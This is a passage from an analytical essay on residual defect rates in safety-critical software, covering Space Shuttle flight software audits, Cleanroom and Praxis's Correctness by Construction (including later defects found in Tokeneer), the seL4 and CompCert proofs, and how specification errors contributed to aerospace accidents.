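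The defect came from the accumulation of changes since the first flight, not from any single change, and STS-41D was the first mission at risk. On 26 June 1984, its launch stopped six seconds before lift-off, after the engines had started, for reasons unrelated to the defect. Otherwise, the crew would have flown with the defect. Switching to the backup would have helped only within four seconds of the failed attempt to separate the boosters, because PASS would have cut the boosters' power after that.

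IBM reported its concern to NASA after the aborted launch. Engineers first thought that the controller would tolerate the delay, but an urgent test of the actual hardware, only hours before the next scheduled launch, showed that it would not. NASA stopped the preparations, programmers wrote a correction, and the mission flew on 30 August after a two-day delay. Reading the program alone could not have shown this problem, because the defect depended on how another device behaved.

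### Five more defects after Challenger

The Shuttle did not fly for more than two and a half years after January 1986. NASA and its contractors used the time for audits that looked for new examples of past mistakes. They found the propellant defect and four others that Orr considers potentially fatal:

| Found | How | What would trigger the failure | Orr's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1986 | Work on a later computer upgrade | A second engine fails within 1.5 seconds of the start of the propellant process | Below 1 in 240 |
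| April 1986 | IBM developers | The crew enters an invalid number for a flight-control actuator | About 1 in 1,000 |
| July 1986 | A verification test | The software passes too quickly from ascent to landing mode | About 1 in 10,000 |
| October 1986 | Simulator test with a deliberate fault | A particular hardware fault while computers exchange control of equipment | 1 in 18, if the hardware fault occurs |
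| April 1988 | A subcontractor reading the code | An engine fails within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | About 1 in 100,000 |

Some of these numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Orr adds that the chance of a fatal failure from the invalid entry was probably zero, since crews rarely used that display during ascent and reentry.

The invalid-entry defect shows how tests can miss an error that they trigger. The program was designed to reject an invalid number and stop. A programmer had left out a pair of statements that grouped part of the code, so the program displayed the rejection and then overwrote unrelated tables in memory. Testers entered invalid numbers, saw the correct message and passed the code without recording what happened outside the module.

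In 1982, programmers replaced a fixed acceleration limit of 0.05 g with a value that NASA could set for each mission. The supplied value wasn't converted to the units the code used, so the limit became 1.61 g. The Shuttle would have kept firing steering jets and transferring propellant when it should have stopped. Developers had inspected the change but released it without a test. A crew found the error during training, so the defect never flew. Inspection could just as easily miss a wrong unit in a reward function.

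Orr found no further potential loss-of-crew defects after September 1988 in software that had already flown. This is good evidence that the audits removed the most serious defects, though not evidence about any that nobody found. Hundreds of lesser defects remained.

### Estimates of the risk

In a risk assessment that Orr cites, NASA estimated a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would cause a catastrophe during the first flight's ascent and that the ejection seats would then fail to save the crew. For STS-133, one of the last missions, the estimated chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent was 1 in 4,400. The Shuttle no longer had ejection seats by then, so comparing the two figures understates the improvement. Without the seats, the estimate for the first flight would have been higher.

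The estimated risk of losing the crew and vehicle from all causes fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90 over the same period. Software therefore accounted for about 2% of the total both times, ranking as the seventh-largest risk on the first flight and the sixth-largest by STS-133.

The flight record alone could not have supported the figure of 1 in 4,400. No Shuttle was lost to a software error in 135 missions, and by the 3/n rule this shows only that the risk was probably below 1 in 45 per mission. The rest of the support for 1 in 4,400 came from tests, records of past defects and judgement. An average also hides the worst cases, such as the version loaded for the June 1984 launch. Orr estimated that this version had a 1 in 6 chance of the timing error, a hundred times the figure of 1 in 600 for the first flight.

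### Criticism and praise

The 1993 National Research Council committee judged the software and its development process "in the main, excellent". The committee had begun its work because NASA wanted to save money by ending the outside checks. It opposed this, and NASA agreed to keep the checks.

Its main technical criticism was that developers paid too little attention to unusual conditions, such as crew mistakes and hardware failures. The developers' inspections explicitly considered these conditions only for the ends of program loops and for activities that took several passes. A NASA-sponsored study found that rare conditions were the leading cause of the problems discovered late in testing. It concluded that handling them better could have prevented more than half of all failures and more than two-thirds of the most severe ones. Orr's list fits this criticism, since nearly all its defects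 needed an unlikely combination of events.

Inspectors also compared one description of the software with another, such as a module's design with its requirements. They generally did not check whether the requirements were right for the surrounding hardware and software. This method finds conformance errors but can miss specification errors.

In May 1992, on the first flight of the Shuttle Endeavour, the crew was trying to reach an Intelsat satellite when the routine that calculated the engine firings failed to find a solution. The routine compared very precise values for the vehicle's position and speed with limits stored at lower precision. Controllers sent up a value that worked, and narrowly avoided abandoning the satellite's rescue. The committee traced the problem to erroneous requirements and reported that the organisations involved blamed one another. The outside checkers concentrated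 on critical functions, and this routine did not count as one.

The committee also doubted that the outside checks were independent enough. The company doing the checks used its own tools and staff, but the Shuttle programme paid it and a NASA board decided which functions it could examine. NASA moved management of the checks to another centre in 1997, and Zelkowitz and Rus, writing after the move, say that the company chose what to analyse and how. The programme had other weaknesses too. It did not trace hazards of the whole vehicle to particular software requirements, and it assigned important tasks to the "flight software community" instead of to a named person or office.

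Leveson later rejected claims that the software was perfect or had zero defects. She writes in Communications of the ACM that errors occurred in flight and that engineers found others in software that had already flown. None caused the loss of a Shuttle, but some nearly caused the loss of expensive hardware and others kept missions from fully achieving their objectives. Astronauts or controllers could usually recover by hand, which she sees as a warning to designers of fully autonomous systems.

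She still calls the software a remarkable achievement and better than most software today. She credits careful specification and strict control by NASA, along with a stable group of professionals who kept regular hours, knew the astronauts and discouraged individual heroics. The computers' small memory also helped, because it kept the program's functions from growing out of control. If she is right, another team could copy the written procedures and still get worse results.

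Leveson adds that engineers could usually trace the remaining defects to temporary lapses in the process or to periods of low morale. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* (Orr, 2010) places the most significant problems with morale and staff turnover between 1993 and 1998, when aerospace companies were merging. The article with the famous figures appeared in December 1996, before defects from those years had much time to surface.

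## Cleanroom, Correctness by Construction and machine-checked proof

The Shuttle team lowered its defect density by recording every defect and correcting the process that had let it through. Other teams have tried to produce code that has almost no defects when it first runs. They specify the program mathematically, then check the code against the specification by group review, software tools or a complete machine-checked proof. Their published rates range from zero to 5.1 defects per KLOC, but the teams started counting at different stages, so the rates alone don't show which method works best.

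### Cleanroom

Harlan Mills, who also described error seeding, developed the Cleanroom method with colleagues at IBM in the 1980s. The name refers to the dust-free rooms in which manufacturers make computer chips. Linger, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, describes the process as it stood in 1993:

1. Developers specify the program's visible behaviour, then the data it must keep, and finally its processing steps.
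2. They divide the program into increments that users could run, and design one increment at a time.
3. The team verifies each increment by reasoning about the code. Developers do no unit testing and never run the program themselves.
4. A separate certification team runs the increment on a sample of inputs that reflects expected use, and estimates the mean time to failure.
5. The certifiers return any errors to the developers, who must rework and reverify the whole increment if its quality is too low.

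During verification, the reviewers check each control structure in turn. For an "if" statement, they ask whether the program does what the specification requires when the condition is true, and again when it is false. In the cleaning robot's reward function, they should notice the wrong sign, because the specification subtracts ten points for a collision and the code adds ten. They would have no reason to object to the reward for picking up dirt, because it matches the specification.

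Linger reports on projects totalling more than half a million lines of code, which had 0 to 5.1 errors per KLOC and an average of 3.3. These figures include all errors found from the first time the program ran until the end of testing, so they measure what the reviewers missed, not what customers received. Linger puts conventional software at 30 to 50 errors per KLOC when it enters unit testing. If Cleanroom developers initially made as many mistakes, their reviews caught 89% to 93% of them, slightly more than the 85% that Capers Jones gives for formal inspections. However, the careful specifications may have prevented some of the mistakes. Linger gives no source for the conventional figure, and he worked at the IBM centre that taught Cleanroom to other teams. Several of the projects also used only part of the method.

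One project, IBM's COBOL Structuring Facility, has a defect rate for released software. The tool reorganises old COBOL programs without changing what they do. Testing led to 179 corrections in 52,000 new lines, or 3.4 per KLOC, and the rate in use was 0.1 per KLOC. This 34-fold difference is of the same order as the 55-fold difference for the Dassault Systèmes product. Linger does not say what period the 0.1 covers, but he reports that an aerospace company used the tool intensively for six months without finding a reorganised program that behaved differently from the original.

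The two projects with no errors were very small, one a database application of 1,820 lines and the other a 600-line increment of a system program. At the average rate, 600 lines would contain about two errors, and a Poisson distribution gives a 14% chance of none. The increment had no failures in 130 tests, which by the 3/n rule shows only that it probably fails in fewer than one use in 43. Later use in another environment led to a change in its specification, and tests against a specification can't reveal that the specification itself needs changing.

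The highest rate, 5.1 defects per KLOC, came from a printer application that used hundreds of functions from another vendor's code. The team traced all but 1.9 defects per KLOC to that interface and to misunderstandings of the operating system and the C language. Reviewers who reason correctly about their own code can still be wrong about the code it calls.

Testing on samples of expected use has a similar blind spot, since it rarely triggers the unusual conditions that an attacker would look for.

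### Correctness by Construction

The British company Praxis replaced much of this manual reasoning with software tools. *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) describes its approach, Correctness by Construction. Engineers move from requirements to code in small steps, use notations with an exact meaning and check each step before starting the next. They often write the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. They write the code in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, and add contracts that state what each part of the program may assume and must achieve.

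Tools check the code against its contracts before anyone runs it. They can prove, for example, that the program never divides by zero or reads outside an array. Barnes, who worked at Praxis, thinks many of the benefits come even earlier, because writing in an exact notation makes engineers notice cases the requirements leave out.

Chapman (2005), in *Recent results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK*, gives the company's own figures for five projects. Multiplying size by density gives the approximate number of defects behind each:

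| Project | Year | Size in KLOC | Defects per KLOC | Implied defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS (air-traffic information) | 1992 | 197 | 0.75 | 148 |
| SHOLIS (helicopter operations on ships) | 1997 | 27 | 0.22 | 6 |
| MULTOS CA (smart-card security) | 1999 | 100 | 0.04 | 4 |
| SAWCS | 2001 | 39 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Tokeneer (access control) | 2003 | 10 | 0.0 | 0 |

Chapman does not say how long defects were counted for each system. If counting continued until his 2005 presentation, there had been about 13 years to find defects in CDIS and two in Tokeneer, which may explain some of the apparent improvement. *Industrial case study* (Croxford, 2006), another Praxis presentation, lists a one-year warranty next to the 0.04 for MULTOS CA. The defects may have been counted over that year, but Croxford does not say so.

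The last four densities also come from only about 12 defects. One more reported defect would raise the SAWCS figure from 0.05 to 0.08. The zero for Tokeneer is even less informative, because a 10,000-line program with 0.3 detectable defects per KLOC would still have about a 5% chance of showing none.

### What later searches found in Tokeneer

Tokeneer is the only one of the five whose record outsiders have been able to check in detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA) commissioned it to find out whether developers could meet a demanding security standard at a reasonable cost. The software controls the door of a secure room by checking a visitor's smart card and fingerprint. Praxis wrote the 9,939 lines of core code in SPARK and 3,697 lines of supporting code in ordinary Ada, without formal methods.

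The claim of zero defects came from tests in which another company, SPRE, simulated a year of activity. According to Croxford, SPRE found two minor failures in the user documentation and no major or critical ones. The claim therefore leaves out these minor failures and covers only defects that one set of tests could trigger.

Praxis's tools had already missed a potentially serious defect. The program read a time limit in seconds and multiplied it by ten before checking that it was in the permitted range. A large enough number would cause an arithmetic overflow and stop the program, possibly with the door open. The original analysis had left out this kind of overflow check because the tools of the time could not handle it well. Engineers found the defect in 2008, when they ran improved tools on the code before releasing it to the public.

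Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, reports finding another defect in less than an hour, in the second file he opened. The program keeps a flag that should become true whenever it fails to maintain its security log. The line that runs after the program deletes a log file was:

```
AuditSystemFault := AuditSystemFault and not OK;
```

The word "and" should be "or". As written, the code erases the record of an earlier fault when a deletion succeeds, and records a failed deletion only if there was already a fault. Other lines in the same file used "or" correctly. Like the wrong sign in the cleaning robot's reward function, this is a conformance error in one symbol, and it went undetected through formal specification, static analysis, code review and testing. Spinellis wasn't certain it was an error and invited readers to prove him wrong, but it is now one of Tokeneer's known defects.

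By 2011, the core code had five known defects, or 0.50 per KLOC. Newer analysis tools and a newer compiler had found the other three, including one in code that the programmers had deliberately hidden from the SPARK tools. Barnes describes two of the five as harmless in the program as it stands and three as potential security weaknesses. She says that the latest tools, at their strictest setting, would have caught one of the three weaknesses, and a proof of the remaining security properties would have caught another. Checking which lines the tests had run could have revealed the third. Croxford had reported that the tests covered every statement and branch, so either the tests missed that defect despite full coverage or the coverage was incomplete.

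A density of 0.50 is higher than Praxis's figure for any other project except CDIS. Tokeneer may be worse than the others, but a simpler explanation is that more people searched it for defects after release. The other programs' measured densities might also be higher if outsiders could examine them the same way.

Barnes reports that the most significant errors found in later reviews were in the project's supporting code, which the same engineers had written without formal methods. This is some evidence that the method helped, though the supporting code may also have been harder to get right because it dealt with outside devices.

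Derek Jones was less impressed. *Bursting the formal methods bubble* (Martyn, 2017) reproduces an exchange in which Martyn cited the NSA's favourable verdict. Jones pointed out that Martyn's own company had done the work, and said he had searched and found only congratulations from "the usual suspects". He also remarked that those involved made much of a count of only two bugs. The five defects known by 2011 partly rebut his criticism, because real scrutiny after release uncovered them, but they also show that two was too low.

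Later work has strengthened the proof. *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014*, by Moy, reports that engineers translated Tokeneer into a newer version of SPARK and reduced the number of unproved checks from 234 to 39. They justified the remaining 39 by hand, so "fully verified" still includes some human judgement. They also planted four security flaws in the code, and the tools detected all four. Moy was writing for AdaCore, which sells the tools, and planted flaws may not be representative of real ones. Even if the four were a random sample of possible flaws, detecting all of them would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%.

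Researchers also looked for problems in Tokeneer's requirements by building a separate model of them and using it to generate situations in which one expected condition was false. They found nine anomalies. In one, a security officer tries to load new settings from a faulty disk and the system installs its default settings instead, which may let people enter after the intended closing time. The researchers considered such accidents unlikely, but neither the formal development nor the earlier testing had ruled them out.

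### What the seL4 proof establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that must run with full control of the hardware. Its proof covers everything the verified C code does, whereas Praxis had proved selected properties. When seL4's developers completed the first proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

Heiser and his co-authors use a tiny program to show why testing can't give the same assurance. The program divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Tests with 4 and 2 and with 8 and 16 run every line and both branches without an error, but the program divides by zero when the numbers are 0 and −1. A tester can easily think of that case, but no one can be sure of thinking of every such case in a kernel.

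The proof connects three descriptions of seL4. Choosing which task, or thread, to run next shows how they differ:

- **Abstract specification:** the kernel may choose any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing.
- **Executable specification:** the kernel looks through queues in order of priority and takes turns within each queue.
- **C code:** the kernel carries out that search efficiently, using pointers and arrays.

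The developers proved that each more detailed description refines the one above it, which means that it never does anything the other does not allow. Suppose R is a relation that matches a detailed state s with an abstract state σ, and an arrow stands for one step of the system. For every possible step they had to show that:

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

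If this holds for every step and the two descriptions match at the start, they always match. The developers proved this between the two specifications and again between the executable specification and the C code, so the C code refines the abstract specification. They wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

The proof assumes nothing about how other programs behave, so it also holds when they are faulty or malicious. It implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes, never uses a null pointer, never writes outside an array and always finishes a system call.

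All of this depends on what the specification allows. For example, the abstract rule for choosing a thread permits a kernel that always picks the idle thread and never does any work. The executable specification excludes such a kernel, but the final theorem about the abstract specification alone would not. Likewise, a proof that the cleaning robot's code matched its specification would not fix the error in the specification.

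The first proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the assembly code and hardware worked, and that 1,200 lines of start-up code left the kernel in a valid state. Part of the argument about memory management was informal, and the proof covered only computers with a single processor. Its developers considered an error in the proof checker very unlikely, because the part that must be correct is small.

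### The bugs that testing had left

The project provides a rare measurement of how many defects testing had missed. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group behind seL4, reports 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects found 16 before the verification of the C code began in earnest, and the verification found the other 144. Dividing by the 8,700 lines of C gives these densities:

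| How the bugs came to light | Bugs | Per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and early use | 16 | 1.8 |
| Verification | 144 | 16.6 |
| Total | 160 | 18.4 |

Testing had therefore left at least 16.6 bugs per KLOC, or 19.2 if the divisor includes only the 7,500 lines that the proof covered. The article by Heiser and his co-authors describes the overlap slightly differently, saying that verification found all 160 bugs and that other methods also found 16 of them. Under either description, 144 bugs had escaped testing.

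This is a much better measure of residual defects than most, because verification examined every possible behaviour instead of relying on observed failures. It is still weak evidence about commercial software on release. The 16 bugs amount to a removal efficiency of 10%, compared with the 40% that Capers Jones gives for unit testing alone, so the kernel had probably had only light testing. More thorough testing by a company would have found some of the other 144.

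Most of the bugs were simple. Programmers had made typing errors, misread the specification or failed to update every part of the code after a change. Many could still have crashed the kernel or created a security weakness. The C code contained no deeper design errors, because the developers had already found those while proving the executable specification.

The start-up code had no such check. If it began with 19.2 undetected bugs per KLOC, like the verified code, its 1,200 lines would have contained about 23. The developers have had many years to find them, but the estimate shows how many bugs can remain in a small part the proof doesn't cover.

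### How the proof has grown

The proof has since grown to well over a million lines, and some of the original assumptions are no longer needed. Heiser reports in his 2026 article that a separate set of tools now proves that the compiled program has the same meaning as the C code in the proof. An error in the compiler would therefore show up as a failed proof.

Further proofs about the specification show that seL4 can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning it can stop one program from reading another's data, changing it or using up its memory. These proofs make some specification errors much less likely. Heiser notes that no one can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

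The proofs do not apply equally to every version of the kernel. In March 2026, they still covered only a single processor core, though work on several cores was under way. Heiser expected the verification of a version that runs safety-critical and ordinary tasks together to finish in 2027. Programs might also leak information through how long operations take, because the hardware model leaves out timing. The proofs also assume that the assembly code, start-up code and physical processor work correctly.

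Changes to verified code need new proofs too. When developers altered less than 5% of the kernel to speed up communication between programs, the change broke properties that much of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work.

### Testing verified software

Independent tests of verified programs give an idea of how well the guarantees hold in practice. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs whose meaning is unambiguous. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made an error.

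"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One was CompCert, whose developers had written a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program.

*A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the finding that CompCert had none of the bugs that Csmith found in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested. Those stages rewrite a program to make it faster, and CompCert's proof covered them. Six of CompCert's errors that produced wrong code were in its front end, which prepared the source program for the verified stages and had no proof at the time. In one, the compiler compared −1 with a small positive number as if both were unsigned, and got the wrong answer.

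Two other errors came from an incomplete model of the processor. The model omitted a limit on the size of numbers in certain instructions, so the compiler could use numbers that were too large to fit, even though the proof was correct for the model.

CompCert's developers responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested a version from early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no further wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence that the verified stages are correct, but only for the kinds of program that Csmith generates.

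Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They used both code review and testing, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, files and other software | 11 |
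| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs could crash a server or return wrong results to users. Several of the 11 in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the surrounding system, such as that the network would never deliver the same message twice. The errors in the tools were more worrying in principle, because they could undermine the guarantee itself. However, the researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, which are the rules the computers use to reach agreement and are notoriously difficult to get right.

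Attackers have also tried to break into systems that run on seL4. The US military research programme HACMS paid a team to attack its vehicles before and after developers had secured them. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2017) says this kept the verification work focused on realistic threats. In 2021, the military research agency DARPA invited people at the hacker conference DEF CON to take over a drone protected by seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. The result is encouraging, but it does not give a failure rate without a record of how many people tried and for how long.

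Knowing where bugs are likely to be makes further testing more efficient. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs the researchers found.

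## Errors in requirements and specifications

Three of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were in the specifications. Studies of spacecraft and other safety-critical systems suggest that such errors cause many serious failures, but most published defect counts are a poor way to detect them.

### Two spacecraft losses in 1999

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent in 1999. Nobody knows the cause for certain, but Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the most likely explanation. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that signalled contact with the ground, and the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the lander from tipping over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software apparently treated this signal as a landing, and when it began to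 use the sensor data 40 metres above the surface, it shut down the engines. The lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

Engineers knew about the false signals, but the software requirements did not describe them, so the software's designers did not allow for them. That omission was a specification error. In the same year, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant in a file for the rocket's upper stage. This was a conformance error, because the constant differed from the value the engineers intended, and comparing the two would have revealed the mistake.

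The boundary isn't always clear. The lander's requirements included a general statement that the software must protect against a premature touchdown signal, so a strict reader could call the software's failure to do so a conformance error.

Most published defect densities mainly count conformance errors, where the code departs from its specification. Tests and proofs usually take the specification as correct, and static analysers don't use it at all. Users notice some specification errors after release, but a firm may record their complaints as requests for new features and leave them out of its defect count. Capers Jones's averages, which include errors from requirements and design, are an exception.

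### Origins of aerospace incidents

Investigations of serious incidents can reveal specification errors that testing missed. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. Two NASA teams collected them over two years from mission archives, accident reports and other published sources. Thirty-one involved spacecraft, 18 launch vehicles, aircraft or missiles, and the other six were well-known medical or commercial cases. Seven of the incidents killed people, and 19 destroyed a vehicle or ended a mission.

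| Classification | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the error was** | | |
| Code or logic | 32 | 58% |
| Configurable data | 9 | 16% |
| Unexpected sensor input | 8 | 15% |
| Command or operator input | 6 | 11% |
| **Other judgements, which can overlap** | | |
| Software gave wrong output instead of stopping | 47 | 85% |
| Additional code could have prevented the incident | 22 | 40% |
| Traditional programming error | 10 | 18% |
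| Engineers could not reasonably have known of the problem | 9 | 16% |

The paper's abstract gives 16% for traditional programming errors, but its main text gives 18%, which matches the 10 incidents in its table. Prokop attributes none of the incidents to a programming language, compiler, development tool or operating system. Even if the 55 incidents were a random sample, finding none would be consistent with a true share of up to about 5%. The tests with Csmith found compiler bugs, but other errors seem to be much more common causes of serious incidents.

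The 18% figure covers programming errors such as badly timed interactions between tasks and simple slips in the code, which is a narrower category than conformance errors. Prokop classifies a reversed sign in a Space Shuttle engine coefficient as a data error rather than a programming error, although it is the same kind of mistake as the wrong sign in the cleaning robot's reward function. She also classifies the Mars Climate Orbiter incident as a data error. NASA lost that spacecraft after a ground software file used English units instead of metric ones. Six incidents with wrong data are in neither the programming nor the missing-code category. Adding them to the 10 programming errors would raise the total to 16, or 29%.

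The 40% figure for missing code isn't the share of specification errors either. The teams asked whether adding code could have averted each incident, and hindsight makes that question easier to answer. Prokop notes that real requirements are rarely detailed enough to cover such cases. When F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line in 2007, their navigation and communication systems failed. She doubts anyone would have written a requirement about the date line and suggests a realistic test might have been a better way to find the error.

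Investigators can also classify the same accident differently. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its guidance software tried to convert a number to a format too small to hold it. Prokop counts this as a traditional programming error with no missing code. Leveson blames specification and design errors, because the software came from the Ariane 4 and the faulty function served no purpose on the new rocket. Both descriptions are reasonable. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), a study of a radiation machine that gave patients fatal overdoses, Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake.

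The study has no data on how much software flew without trouble, so it can't give a defect density. It also covers only severe incidents caused by errors that escaped testing, and testing removes coding errors more effectively than errors in requirements. The proportions therefore describe the errors behind serious incidents, not all the errors programmers make. Prokop deliberately left for later research the question of why people wrote the software as they did.

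She concludes that if missing requirements cause many failures and compilers cause few, writing a backup system in a different programming language gives little protection. In her view, the two teams building the main and backup systems should start from different requirements and test separately.

### Voyager and Galileo

In a 1993 paper, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft that engineers caught before they could cause an accident. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Colyer, 2017) summarises her paper. Integration and system testing had uncovered 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. According to Prokop, Lutz found that requirements were the most common source of such safety-related errors.

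This is useful support for the incident study because it does not depend on which errors happened to cause a disaster, but it covers only the dangerous errors that tests detected on two projects at one laboratory. More requirements errors may appear later. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers of complicated systems such as spacecraft continue to discover requirements during deployment and afterwards. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, also by Lutz and Mikulski, examines changes that followed in-flight problems on seven spacecraft, all of which would be missing from a defect count that stops at launch.

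### Faults found in the SHOLIS specification

The best data on errors in a specification come from SHOLIS, one of the Praxis projects in the previous section. The system warns a ship's crew when wind or other conditions exceed the limits for helicopter operations. The customer supplied more than 4,000 requirements in English, and Praxis used them to write a specification of about 300 pages in English and the mathematical notation Z. The program had about 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements.

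King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, report that the project found 330 faults in 19 person-years of work. An earlier paper, *The Value of Verification*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, gives the percentages by phase. The numbers of faults and the rates below follow from those percentages and totals:

| Phase | Share of faults | Approximate faults | Share of effort | Faults per person-month |
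|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.5% | 12 | 5% | – |
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 53 | 2.5% | 9.3 |
| High-level design | 1.5% | 5 | 2% | – |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.5% | 87 | 17.5% | – |
| Unit test | 16% | 53 | 25% | 0.9 |
| Integration test | 1% | 3 | 1% | 1.4 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 18 | 4% | 2.0 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 71 | 9.5% | 3.3 |
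| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| Management and other work | 8% | 26 | 32% | – |

The table gives rates only for phases whose main purpose was to find faults. Proof of the specification found faults about ten times as fast as unit testing. A seminar slide, *Fault Breakdown*, has slightly different percentages that put integration testing ahead of code proof, but integration testing found only three or four faults, so that difference means little. The top two phases are the same in both versions.

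Two groups that examined the same specification allow a more direct comparison. Both the developers and an independent team had already reviewed it formally. The independent team then wrote about 300 pages of system tests from it while two engineers worked on the proofs. With similar effort, the test writers found four faults in the specification and the provers found 50, or about one for every six pages. Those 50 faults amount to 1.9 per KLOC of the program, more than eight times the density of delivered defects that Praxis reported for SHOLIS.

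Most of the proofs checked preconditions. In Z, an engineer describes an operation by relating the state of the system before it to the state afterwards. A precondition proof asks whether a valid state afterwards exists in every situation where the engineer expects the operation to work. If an operation adds one to a number that may already be at its maximum, for example, no valid result exists and the proof fails. King and colleagues sorted 32 of the faults that these proofs revealed:

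| Fault in the specification | Number |
|---|---|
| Operation contradicted itself or a general rule of the system | 11 |
| Missing case | 7 |
| Well-defined behaviour that did not meet the requirements | 6 |
| Missing information about earlier events, such as whether the user had made a selection | 4 |
| No stated value for part of the result | 4 |

The proof calculations did not directly expose all of these faults. In 10 of the 32 cases, those involving wrong behaviour or missing values, the specification passed the precondition check, but the engineer noticed the problem while working out exactly what the specification meant. The six cases of wrong behaviour most closely resemble the cleaning robot's reward for picking up the same dirt repeatedly. To find them, someone had to compare the formal text with an informal understanding of what the system was for, which no calculation could do.

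Proof also missed many errors that later tests found. King and colleagues say that faults found in system validation often came from the requirements, or from translating them incorrectly into Z, but they do not say how many did. If half of the 71 system validation faults did, the proofs would have found about 50 of 86 specification faults, or 58%.

The rates need some caution because SHOLIS was a commercial project, not a controlled experiment. Specification proof came early, when many faults remained, while code proof came mostly after unit testing had removed some. King and colleagues, three of whom worked for Praxis, had not analysed how serious the faults were. They also exclude the effort of writing the specification from the proof effort, because they would have written it anyway. If all of that effort were included, the proof's rate would fall to about 3.1 faults per person-month,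 slightly below the rate for system validation. The project is also old, and Ladkin (2016) points out in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* that formal techniques have improved since then.

### Changes to the seL4 specifications

The seL4 project reached a similar result when its developers proved that the executable specification agreed with the abstract one. Heiser and his co-authors report that this step led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes related to bugs in the design or algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

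The bugs included missing checks on user input, assumptions that were not always true while the kernel ran, and operations whose side effects temporarily broke a rule the rest of the kernel relied on. These were deeper mistakes than the bugs in the C code.

Half of 500 is 250 changes, or about 29 per thousand lines of the finished C code, compared with 18.4 bugs per thousand lines in the code. There were probably fewer than 250 separate bugs, because one bug could require changes to both specifications, but the comparison still suggests that the specifications needed at least as much correction as the code. *KerSpecGen*, a later paper on using language models to help write kernel specifications, describes drafting them as labour-intensive and error-prone.

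### Leveson's argument and the reply

Leveson argues that software usually causes accidents by doing something wrong, rarely by ceasing to work. This was true of nearly all the software-related accidents she knows of, and in most of them the components met their specifications but interacted dangerously. On the Ariane 5, for example, both guidance computers shut themselves down as their designers had intended, so the backup gave no protection.

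Her five spacecraft accidents only partly support this. Specification errors were important in the losses of the Ariane 5 and the Mars Polar Lander. But the Titan failure came from a wrong constant and the Mars Climate Orbiter's from wrong units, which look more like conformance errors. In the fifth case, contact with the SOHO solar observatory was temporarily lost after faulty changes to ground procedures and mistakes by operators. Prokop's larger sample doesn't settle the question either. Even if specification errors caused all 22 incidents with missing code, that would be 40% of the total, and the origins of many of the others are unclear. The evidence supports the claim that flawed requirements are a leading cause of serious software accidents, but it doesn't show that they cause most of them.

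Hall, who advocates formal methods, agrees that requirements errors are the most common kind. He replies that formal methods help engineers find errors early, when they are cheaper to fix, and that the aim should be to address the major risks, not to prove every piece of a system. SHOLIS and seL4 are good evidence that formal work exposes many specification errors before anyone tests the finished program. They are weaker evidence about errors caused by facts missing from the specification, and the later SHOLIS tests show that many requirements errors can remain after the proofs are done.

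Leveson also attributes flawed specifications partly to how organisations work. She calls complacency the root cause of most of the other factors in the five accidents, which included budget cuts and unclear responsibility. Formal notation does not remove these problems, though it can make gaps in a specification harder to overlook.

Writing a formal specification for the Mars Polar Lander might have prompted someone to ask what the software should do if a sensor signalled contact before landing. But a proof would have covered the false signals only if someone who knew about them had added them to the model. Testing the software with the real legs and sensors, as Prokop recommends for spacecraft generally, could have revealed the false signals even if nobody had written them down.

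## What the lowest defect rates cost

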